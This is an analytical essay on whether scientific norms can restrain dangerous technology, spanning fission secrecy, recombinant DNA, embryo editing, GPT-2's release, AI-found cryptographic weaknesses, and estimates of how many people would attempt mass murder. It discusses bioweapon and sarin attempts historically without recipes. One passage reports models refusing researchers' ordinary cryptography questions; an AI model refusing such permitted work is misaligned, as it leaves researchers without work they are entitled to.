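Scientists in a small field find it harder to hide their work than governments do, because they review each other's papers and grant applications, hire each other's students and meet at the same conferences. Governments can hide a weapons programme from one another for years. Scientists can also lose their careers if they lose their colleagues' respect. If a moral norm can stop dangerous work without inspectors, it should be able to do so in a small scientific field. The companies that build the most capable AI are a similar community, because there are few of them and their researchers often know one another.

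### The attempt to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In January 1939 he learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, and those neutrons split other nuclei, a bomb might be possible. Szilard had fled Europe and was living in New York. In February he wrote to the physicist Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists might keep results on this question to themselves.

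Joliot's group found the neutrons and published the result in March. When Szilard's circle then asked him directly to stop publishing, he refused because his group did not want to lose credit and he expected the news to get out anyway. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The Americans, who had been holding back their own papers, gave up and published too.

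Szilard's next plan dealt with the problem of credit. The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser describe it in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025). Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, and the editors would record the date but hold back anything dangerous. Nobody could enforce this plan either, but it became easier to follow after war broke out. In October 1939 even Joliot's group put its latest work in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences.

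Withholding results probably did some good. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, measured less pure graphite and concluded that graphite would not work, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the Germans. But not every physicist withheld results. In June 1940, two in California published their discovery of element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium.

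According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the leading American journal. They took this as confirmation that the Americans were working on a bomb, and pressed their own government harder to start work on one. From 1942 the US Army replaced voluntary restraint with background checks and strict limits on what each scientist could know, but Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

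### Why one dissenter is enough

Joliot, who meant no harm, illustrates a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is worthwhile, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The more people there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly mistaken.

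For example, suppose that publishing a certain result would do 10 units of net harm. Every laboratory that has the result wants to do good, but their estimates of the net effect vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5. A laboratory publishes if it expects any net benefit. To get this wrong, it has to overestimate by more than two standard deviations, which has a probability p of 2.3 per cent. If n laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

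1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a norm of caution leads laboratories to publish only when they expect a net benefit of more than 5 units, a laboratory would have to overestimate the benefit by three standard deviations to publish, and p falls to 0.13 per cent.

| Laboratories with the result | Chance that one publishes, without the norm | Chance that one publishes, with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
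| 5 | 11% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |

The norm makes each laboratory about 17 times less likely to publish, but 100 laboratories that follow it are together slightly more dangerous than five that don't.

Talking to one another helps much more. If the five laboratories agreed to publish only if at least three were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall from 11 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, even without the norm of caution. But they would have to know who else had the result, and any that were outvoted would have to accept the vote.

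Real laboratories read the same papers and share many opinions, so their errors are not independent. A lone mistake is therefore less likely than in the table, but a vote is also less reliable, because the majority may be wrong together. Deferring to the majority can be a mistake even when errors are independent, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right, as when a scientist exposes a danger that colleagues would rather keep quiet. The calculation assumes that everyone means well, but someone who wants fame or intends harm may publish regardless of the estimate.

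### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg, David Baltimore of MIT and several others published a letter in three leading journals asking scientists everywhere to stop some kinds of experiment, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

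The following February, biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They proposed rules that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, and kept the pause in place for the time being. In June 1976 the American government turned most of their proposals into official guidelines for researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A university laboratory that broke the rules risked losing its grants, but private companies did not have to follow the rules.

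In 1977, soon after the guidelines were issued, researchers in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene. They later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with certified DNA.

The public also took part in regulating the research. On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a special hearing on the research. A review board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn, questioned the scientists and hosted debates, while the city council threatened a complete ban. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that was stricter than the federal rules and included regular laboratory inspections. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from this and other cases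 that self-policing by scientists is not enough, and that clear rules made with the public can help a field grow.

Conscience probably explains how the pause began, because Berg postponed his own experiment before any regulator had taken an interest. Self-interest helped to sustain it. Lawyers at Asilomar warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone fell ill, and many of those present thought Congress would write rules if they did not. The scientists also gave up little by pausing, because few laboratories could do the experiments, nobody was yet selling a product, and everyone expected to resume within a year or two.

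The Asilomar conference is a weaker precedent for preventing misuse than its fame suggests, because the scientists were worried about accidents and the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Someone who fears causing an accident has a personal reason to be careful, which an attacker lacks. At the time, the Soviet biological weapons programme was taking up the same techniques the scientists were discussing.

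### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, scientists at an international summit had declared that it would be irresponsible to do this until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui knew of this position and presented his results at the second summit in the series.

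The He Jiankui case is a problem for anyone who trusts small communities to restrain their members, because several scientists abroad knew of his plans. Some told him privately that they disapproved, but none alerted the public in time. A norm against doing something works poorly unless people who learn of a plan to do it are also expected to report it.

Punishment came quickly, but only after the children had been born. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China then changed its criminal law to ban implanting edited embryos. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

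The reaction may have deterred others. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead after health officials called it premature. He's experiment also produced a third child, but no one has announced such a birth outside it. Investors have since funded American start-ups that study embryo editing, however, so the norm against it may be weakening as the technique improves. Punishing the first breach can still protect later children, but punishment would come too late after the release of a pathogen.

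In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize it and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

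The idea spread fairly quickly. Scientists met at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June 2025 to discuss it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists have found it harder to agree on which research to restrict. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the mirror ribosome that would produce them would also be a major step towards a mirror cell.

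Giving up one's own research project is good evidence of conscience. But the scientists who did so thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company depends on making one. No laboratory is able to break the norm yet. The real test will come when several can, say ten, because any one of them could then break it alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### Counting the technologies nobody built

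Individual stories can support almost any conclusion, so some researchers have tried to collect cases systematically. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says many need much more investigation.

His examples vary widely. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

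Many of the cases provide little evidence about morality. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. The list attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. It also includes a project to improve radio communication by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963 and lost interest mainly because communications satellites did the job better. When people drop a technology because it is useless or unprofitable, we learn nothing about whether they would give up one they badly wanted.

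Maas recognizes this problem and says that the reasons for restraint are often hard to untangle. He also points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that states built, but abandoned plans end up in footnotes or leave no public record, and people later assume that they would never have worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger. A list of successes also doesn't show how many tempting and dangerous technologies people faced in total. Leaving 160 alone would be an excellent record out of 200, but a poor one out of 20,000.

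The research group AI Impacts dealt with one of these problems by looking for technologies that would have been very valuable. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three. One was geoengineering, here mainly spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The others were nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people gave up:

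| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Ethics boards, which face blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

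These figures are very uncertain. A companion essay, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the cost of avoiding nuclear power at up to tens of billions of dollars a year. It also identifies the main weakness of the evidence, which is that the decision-makers would not have received most of the benefit. A vaccine company could not have collected the trillions that the world would have saved by ending the pandemic earlier. An AI company can charge for its model, so it faces a much stronger temptation than the decision-makers in these cases did.

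The essay finds that social norms are most powerful when they back up enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would be fined, but it would also lose its standing among doctors and might not survive. Scientists have the most influence early on, and a single prominent scientist can have a large effect. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as almost taboo until one of them defied the norm in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold.

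That result is encouraging for the mirror-life campaign but discouraging for AI, which already has an enormous industry. Maas's essay also notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, neither of which is true of AI. AI Impacts adds that most past dangers grew with the amount of technology in use, so people who feared nuclear waste could be pleased with a norm that prevented half the power plants. Preventing half of AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

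The cases also show that a strong norm can be mistaken. If the estimates in the table are even roughly right, caution about challenge trials caused more deaths than most of the disasters people cite to justify caution.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it chose to publish only a small version because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

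In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, partly because he did not want to set a precedent for ignoring a developer's safety concerns. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own version, which they estimated would take about $50,000 of computing to reproduce. They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because it was so easy to copy. Although Leahy had been persuaded to hold back, the students had not, and their release was enough to make the model available.

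OpenAI's motives for holding the model back were probably mixed. It had little to gain from spam, and it invited outside researchers to study the risks, but critics accused it of using fear as publicity. The commercial motive became clearer in 2020, when the company began selling access to GPT-3 without publishing the weights. From then on, keeping a model private was both a safety measure and a way to make money. In August 2025, as Chinese open-weight models were spreading widely, OpenAI released two open-weight models far more capable than the one it had held back.

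GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the early alarm about it may have made later warnings less believable. Any norm of caution carries this risk, because scientists who act without proof of danger will often be wrong in public, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

### Withholding attacks on encryption

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed a more serious case. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own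 systems to post-quantum encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic had behaved differently in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Claude Mythos Preview had helped find improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to have published attacks that could not yet hurt anyone and withheld those that might. Security researchers have long followed a similar norm of telling whoever can repair a flaw before telling the public.

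But the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress with the National Security Agency (NSA) since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei could not establish whether all three had paused, but a day later Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cited a Reuters report that they had.

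The joint statement does not mention a pause, and it argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause. The government helped shape the companies' public statement, as the companies had consulted officials on what to disclose and when. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, the White House issued a coordinated statement the same day to calm the public after a week of alarming warnings.

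All three motives fit these events. The companies' staff may well have been horrified at the idea of exposing everyone's bank accounts. The companies also gave up little by withholding the attacks, since none of them sells a product for breaking encryption and all of them depend on encryption. And a company that refused a request from the NSA could expect stricter rules. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), a protest by an academic cryptographer, cites a report that the agency was considering security clearances for such research and privileged access to its results. Because the government asked for restraint, this case can't show that the companies would have held back without being asked.

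Cryptographers also disagree about whether holding back is right. They trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so publishing an attack is usually helpful. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that such testing strengthens cryptography. On December 8 Anthropic also banned customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It expected the ban to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but admitted the ban might block the design of new cryptography and some pure mathematics. Grubbs reports that models were already refusing colleagues' ordinary research questions, and fears the restrictions will hinder the people who have to repair the damage.

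The time gained by staying silent depends on how many others can make the same discovery. Mowshowitz estimates between a few months and a year or two, and warns that nobody will know in the meantime what an attacker might find. As in 1940, the silence also gives rivals information. They now know that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which may be the most useful hint they could get. The companies could hardly avoid giving this hint, because nobody would hurry to replace working encryption without being told why.

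### Staff who think the models are too dangerous

Employees may hold a norm that their company doesn't share. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The employees' main worry is that people can't control the models, which is a different danger from misuse but involves the same decision about release.

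The employees have expertise that outsiders lack, and their refusal to take part would hurt a company more than anyone else's. Several told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, which suggests that the norm is stronger among staff than among executives. Talking anonymously to a reporter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the report is better evidence of what employees believe than of what they would give up.

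The companies have strong reasons to release their models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI was about to release its Astra model widely, but it first gave only trusted testers access to the most powerful hacking abilities. That compromise satisfied both audiences, so it reveals little about which one mattered more to OpenAI.

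Government pressure is hard to rule out here too. According to VandeHei, the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. When a company holds a model back without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether its executives had moral concerns or the government objected.

Keeping a model inside the company isn't necessarily a sacrifice either, because the company can use it for its own research and sell products based on it while competitors can't study it. A better test of conscience is whether a company gives up something it can't get back another way, such as time. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. A delay like that sets a company back in a race with competitors, but the added security also protects the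 model from theft, which Anthropic would want even if it cared only about profit.

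## How many people would cause mass death, and whether norms reach them

Joliot, He Jiankui and the students who copied GPT-2 broke norms without wanting to hurt anyone, but a norm against catastrophic misuse also has to restrain people who do want to. The expected-attackers formula depends on how common such people are, and Bostrom gave no data for his figure of more than one in a million. Nobody can measure the share directly, because would-be mass murderers have good reason to hide their plans and no ethical experiment could offer people the means. The indirect evidence comes from groups that tried to kill on a large scale, airline pilots who deliberately crashed, and surveys about wanting to see society burn. Estimates from these sources differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

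### Groups that tried

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In 1990 members drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. In 1993 they tried anthrax. Nobody seems to have fallen ill from either. In March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. Twelve people died and as many as 6,000 were hurt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use*.

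Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, but Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that only about a dozen personally carried out its killings and its chemical and biological attacks. Many others helped, often without knowing what they were helping with. Japan had about 125 million people, so the dozen were roughly one in 10 million.

That figure leaves out anyone in Japan who had similar wishes but no cult to join. But most countries never had a group like Aum, so applying Japan's rate to the whole world may overestimate the number.

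The people willing to join al-Qaeda's programme are harder to count. *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* gives a timeline of terrorists' attempts to get such weapons. Mowatt-Larssen, who compiled it, had led the American government's effort to find out whether al-Qaeda had any. The group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian former army captain to work on anthrax in Afghanistan, until the American invasion of 2001 ended the project. Because al-Qaeda's leaders kept the work secret from most members, a count of those who took part would be small and would not show how many others would have joined if asked.

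Very few people have tried to kill nearly everyone. In 1972 the Chicago police arrested two college students who had planned to wipe out most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a chosen few. Two of their recruits had gone to the police.

### Pilots who crash on purpose

Airline pilots are better evidence of what people do when killing is easy, because a pilot can kill hundreds of people without buying a weapon or recruiting anyone. Airlines and regulators screen pilots' health and records, much as the users of a restricted AI model are vetted.

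Official investigators in at least one country pointed to a pilot's deliberate actions in five passenger plane crashes between 1990 and 2024: Royal Air Maroc in 1994, SilkAir in 1997, EgyptAir in 1999, LAM Mozambique in 2013 and Germanwings in 2015. The crashes killed 548 people, including the pilots. Some of the findings are disputed; Egypt, for instance, blamed a mechanical fault for the EgyptAir crash.

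If airlines employed an average of 200,000 pilots during those 35 years, those pilots worked 7 million pilot-years, and one pilot did this for every 1.4 million of them. Over a 30-year career, that is about one pilot in 47,000. Adding two suspected cases, including the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in 2014, would raise the rate to one in 33,000. The risk per flight is far smaller. If airlines averaged 25 million flights a year, it happened on one flight in 175 million.

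Bostrom's one in a million is a share of people, so the closest match is the career figure, which is about twenty times higher. But most of these pilots probably wanted to die, and may have cared little whether their passengers died too. Someone like that might have no interest in releasing a pathogen. The count also misses pilots whom a colleague stopped or discouraged. On the LAM and Germanwings flights, the pilot acted after the other pilot had left the cockpit.

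Mass shootings in the United States suggest that the ease of killing may matter a lot. Almost any American adult can get a gun, and researchers count roughly five to ten public shootings a year that kill four or more people. With about 260 million adults, that is about one shooting a year for every 26 to 52 million adults, far below the pilots' rate. One plausible reason is that a shooter has to get a weapon, choose a place and face the victims, while a pilot in despair is already at the controls. If AI made mass killing as easy as it is for a pilot, the share of people willing to do it might rise even if nobody's values changed.

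### People who say they want chaos

Political scientists have asked the public about destruction more directly. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, developed a scale that measures a desire to start again by destroying the established order. People rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things" and "I think society should be burned to the ground." The researchers used eight American surveys with 10,921 participants to study who agrees and what else those people are inclined to do. In the survey used to build the scale, the average score was 0.17 on a range from 0 to 1, so most people rejected the statements.

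In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put the same questions to 12,250 people in four countries and grouped them by their pattern of answers. A "High Chaos" group, whose answers averaged about 6 out of 7, made up 3 per cent of the British sample, 5 per cent of the American, 8 per cent of the Australian and 10 per cent of the Canadian. Its members mostly agreed even with a statement about fantasizing that a natural disaster would wipe out most of humanity. Another 8 to 13 per cent were "Rebuilders", who wanted to tear down institutions but had little desire for destruction itself.

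Five per cent of American adults is 13 million people. The United States does not have 13 million people trying to end civilization, so nearly all of the High Chaos group must not be planning an attack when they give these answers. The main behaviour Petersen and colleagues studied was willingness to share hostile political rumours. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* quotes their description of the answers as thoughts people entertain "when they sit alone (and, perhaps, lonely) in front of the computer". In PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism*, the researchers say that many people who want to start again imagine doing so without violence.

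Some survey respondents don't answer seriously. When the Pew Research Center asked an online panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes. Agreeing with any of the seven statements on the original Need for Chaos scale raises the score, so someone who agrees with everything looks like a nihilist. Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order to detect such people, and the distribution of scores hardly changed, which was reassuring. But Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found that in their sample the two additions were only weakly related to the other statements and seemed to measure something else.

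The German study does link the scale to violence, but only to what people said about it. Among 817 German speakers, who were not a representative sample, the original scale had a correlation of 0.48 with justifying political violence and 0.35 with saying one would support or take part in illegal or violent action. Squaring these correlations shows that the scale accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the first measure and 12 per cent in the second, but these figures don't measure how many people would act.

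### A range, and what each method misses

| Evidence | Estimate | Why it may be too low | Why it may be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's attackers in Japan | 1 in 10 million people | Leaves out people who had no group or never tried | Most countries had no such group |
| Airline pilots | 1 in 47,000 careers | Screening and a second pilot stop some | Most probably wanted mainly to kill themselves |
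| High Chaos respondents | 3 to 10 in 100 adults | Some people hide violent wishes | Agreeing costs nothing, and some answers are jokes |

The survey figure is useless as a count of attackers, but the other two give a rough range. The lower limit is Aum's rate. The upper limit assumes that half of the pilots would also have killed strangers by another equally easy method, which is probably too high. On these assumptions, between one in 10 million and one in 100,000 people would attempt mass murder if it were easy. Bostrom's guess is in the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

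If all 8 billion people had the means, the expected number of attackers would be between 800 and 80,000. If only 10,000 people had them, it would be between 0.001 and 0.1. Estimates of the share of people who would attack vary by a factor of 100, but the two populations differ by a factor of 800,000. Knowing how many people AI will empower would therefore matter more than knowing that share exactly.

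These figures cover people willing to kill hundreds or thousands. The number of people who would knowingly destroy civilization, including themselves, must be smaller, and the Chicago students are almost the only real evidence about such people. But the larger group is still relevant, because a pathogen might kill far more people than its maker intended.

### Will or skill?

After Aum Shinrikyo's Tokyo attack and September 11, many experts expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back at those predictions about 25 years after Aum was active, when no such catastrophe had happened. Either almost nobody wanted to cause one or those who did were not able to. The reason matters because AI can give people skills much more easily than it can make them want to kill.

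Aum clearly had the will to cause mass death, along with millions of dollars, a medical doctor and a biological programme run by someone who had done doctoral work in virology. For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult to find out what went wrong. The biological programme probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium it worked with, and would have struggled to grow or spread one. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum culture, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness afterwards.

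The chemical programme did better. According to the report's summary on Lawfare, it was even more capable than the subway attack suggested. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary who led the study, explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Bleek, who worked on an early stage of the study, adds that Aum failed as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, so a more careful group might succeed.

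The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, although some experts still doubt it. Whoever sent them had the skill that Aum lacked, but apparently not Aum's will to kill as many people as possible, since some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin. Bleek knows of only these two cases in which anyone outside a government tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon.

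Most terrorists probably don't want to cause mass death either. The Congressional Research Service found that chemical and biological attacks were a small proportion of international terrorist incidents. A group that wants territory or concessions needs supporters, and killing a million people would drive most of them away. Al-Qaeda was an exception, but its results were poor enough that Salama and Hansell (2005) asked in *Does Intent Equal Capability?* whether it could do what it wanted.

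What people want may also depend partly on what they think is possible. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Asahara, by contrast, decided after repeated failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If an AI model had been able to correct his scientists' mistakes, he might never have become discouraged.

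Past attempts are therefore a poor guide to how many people would try once AI had made it easier. Models are already good at troubleshooting experiments, though written advice may not replace the hands-on skill Danzig describes. AI help would most likely benefit people who share Aum's motives but are a little more patient.

### Whether repression creates attackers

Milan Ćirković, the astronomer who argued alongside Rakić for voluntary moral enhancement, thinks Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual too much as a fixed set of people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he asks which experiences make someone willing to destroy civilization. He proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of such people. Some absorb a regime's contempt for human life, while others suffer under the regime and come to hate humanity.

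If so, Bostrom's remedy could create more attackers. Governments that gradually extend surveillance and global policing may slide towards totalitarian rule and radicalize more people, which would give them a reason to watch everyone more closely. Ćirković wants to break this cycle by limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people. He would add these measures to Bostrom's policies, and concedes that in an unlucky world something like the High-tech Panopticon might still be necessary.

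His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death in front of her and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Years later, working at a secret military base, she invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth. The story is psychologically persuasive, but it can't show how often such a thing happens. Even in the novel, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire who never suffered under a dictatorship and turns against humanity because of his radical environmentalism.

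Some evidence supports him. For *Journey to Extremism in Africa* (2017), the United Nations Development Programme interviewed 495 people who had voluntarily joined extremist groups. Of these, 71 per cent said that something the government had done, such as killing or arresting a relative or friend, had finally made them join. But former fighters have a motive to blame the state, and most of them joined insurgencies with local aims. Their complaints were also about soldiers and police, and people may react very differently to a surveillance camera.

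Other cases do not fit. Aum grew up in democratic Japan, and Bleek traces its turn to mass killing to its humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election. This is closer to the theory of Petersen and colleagues, who find the need for chaos strongest in people who crave status and feel they have personally lost it. Totalitarian rule may add to the danger mostly through the state itself. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to make biological weapons, a far larger effort than that of any group of its embittered victims.

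How much Ćirković's circle matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If N people would attack without surveillance, the system multiplies that number by k, and it stops a share s of them, then the number who get through is

N × k × (1 − s)

If N is 8,000, a surveillance system that stops half of all attackers but doubles the number of people who want to attack achieves nothing, because 8,000 still get through. A system that stops 99.9 per cent would let 80 through even if it made ten times as many people willing to attack. The argument is therefore strongest against mediocre surveillance that people bitterly resent. Ćirković gives no estimate of k.

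### What norms could do for different attackers

Some attackers want to carry out an attack partly because everyone will condemn them for it. The two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 expected to become famous, and later school shooters studied and admired them. Stronger condemnation could make an attack more attractive to such people. A norm against giving them attention might work better. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, refused to say the gunman's name.

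How much this could achieve depends on how many attacks are imitations. A 2015 study by Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that each mass killing in the United States prompted about 0.3 more, mostly within two weeks. A later analysis by Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek found no such short-term contagion. If Towers is right, ending all imitation would prevent about 30 per cent of mass killings. The evidence from suicide is better. In 1987 Austrian experts persuaded newspapers to stop sensational reporting of suicides on the Vienna underground, and the number fell by about three-quarters within months. The norm worked by changing what journalists did, without anyone having to find the people at risk.

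Other attackers think they are doing right because their own group approves. Aum's leaders justified murder with a doctrine called *poa*, which Fair Observer traces to a Tibetan Buddhist idea that an advanced practitioner's rituals could help a dying person. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* sets out the justifications that al-Qaeda also developed for weapons of mass destruction. Condemnation from outsiders may only strengthen such a group's belief that it is at war with a corrupt world.

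Bleek writes that normative inhibitions "appear to have played little role" in Aum's move from killing individuals to attacking crowds. They did affect at least one member, Taguchi Shuji, who had helped cover up an accidental death. He said he would report it to the police, and Asahara had him killed. Each crime then made it harder for the others to leave. Ordinary morality would have had its best chance early, before the members had murders to hide.

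A group's own authorities can sometimes change its morality. In July 1997 the imprisoned leaders of Egypt's al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya called for an end to violence, and they later published books arguing that Islamic law had forbidden many of the group's killings. Most of its thousands of members stopped fighting, though the Egyptian state had already jailed many of them, so persuasion was not the only cause. In November 1997, four months after the leaders' call, a faction massacred 62 people at Luxor. Getting most members to stop was a major success against an insurgency, but a faction like the one at Luxor would have been enough to cause mass death if it had had a pathogen.

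Programmes for individuals have a similar record. Studies in several European countries have found that only a small minority of released terrorists commit another terrorist offence, well below the usual reoffending rate for other criminals. Few studies compare participants in deradicalization courses with similar prisoners who did not take part, so it is hard to know whether the courses caused this. In 2009 Saudi Arabia's list of 85 most-wanted militants included 11 men who had been through its rehabilitation programme. Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019, had taken part in two British programmes. If 8,000 potential attackers took a course that permanently changed 95 per cent of them, 400 would remain, and the state would first have needed surveillance to identify all 8,000.

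Ćirković hopes that people radicalized by tyranny will be easier to win back because their anger began as a moral objection. That may be true of people like Ye Wenjie, but it gives little reason to expect the same of someone in the High Chaos group who simply enjoys destruction.

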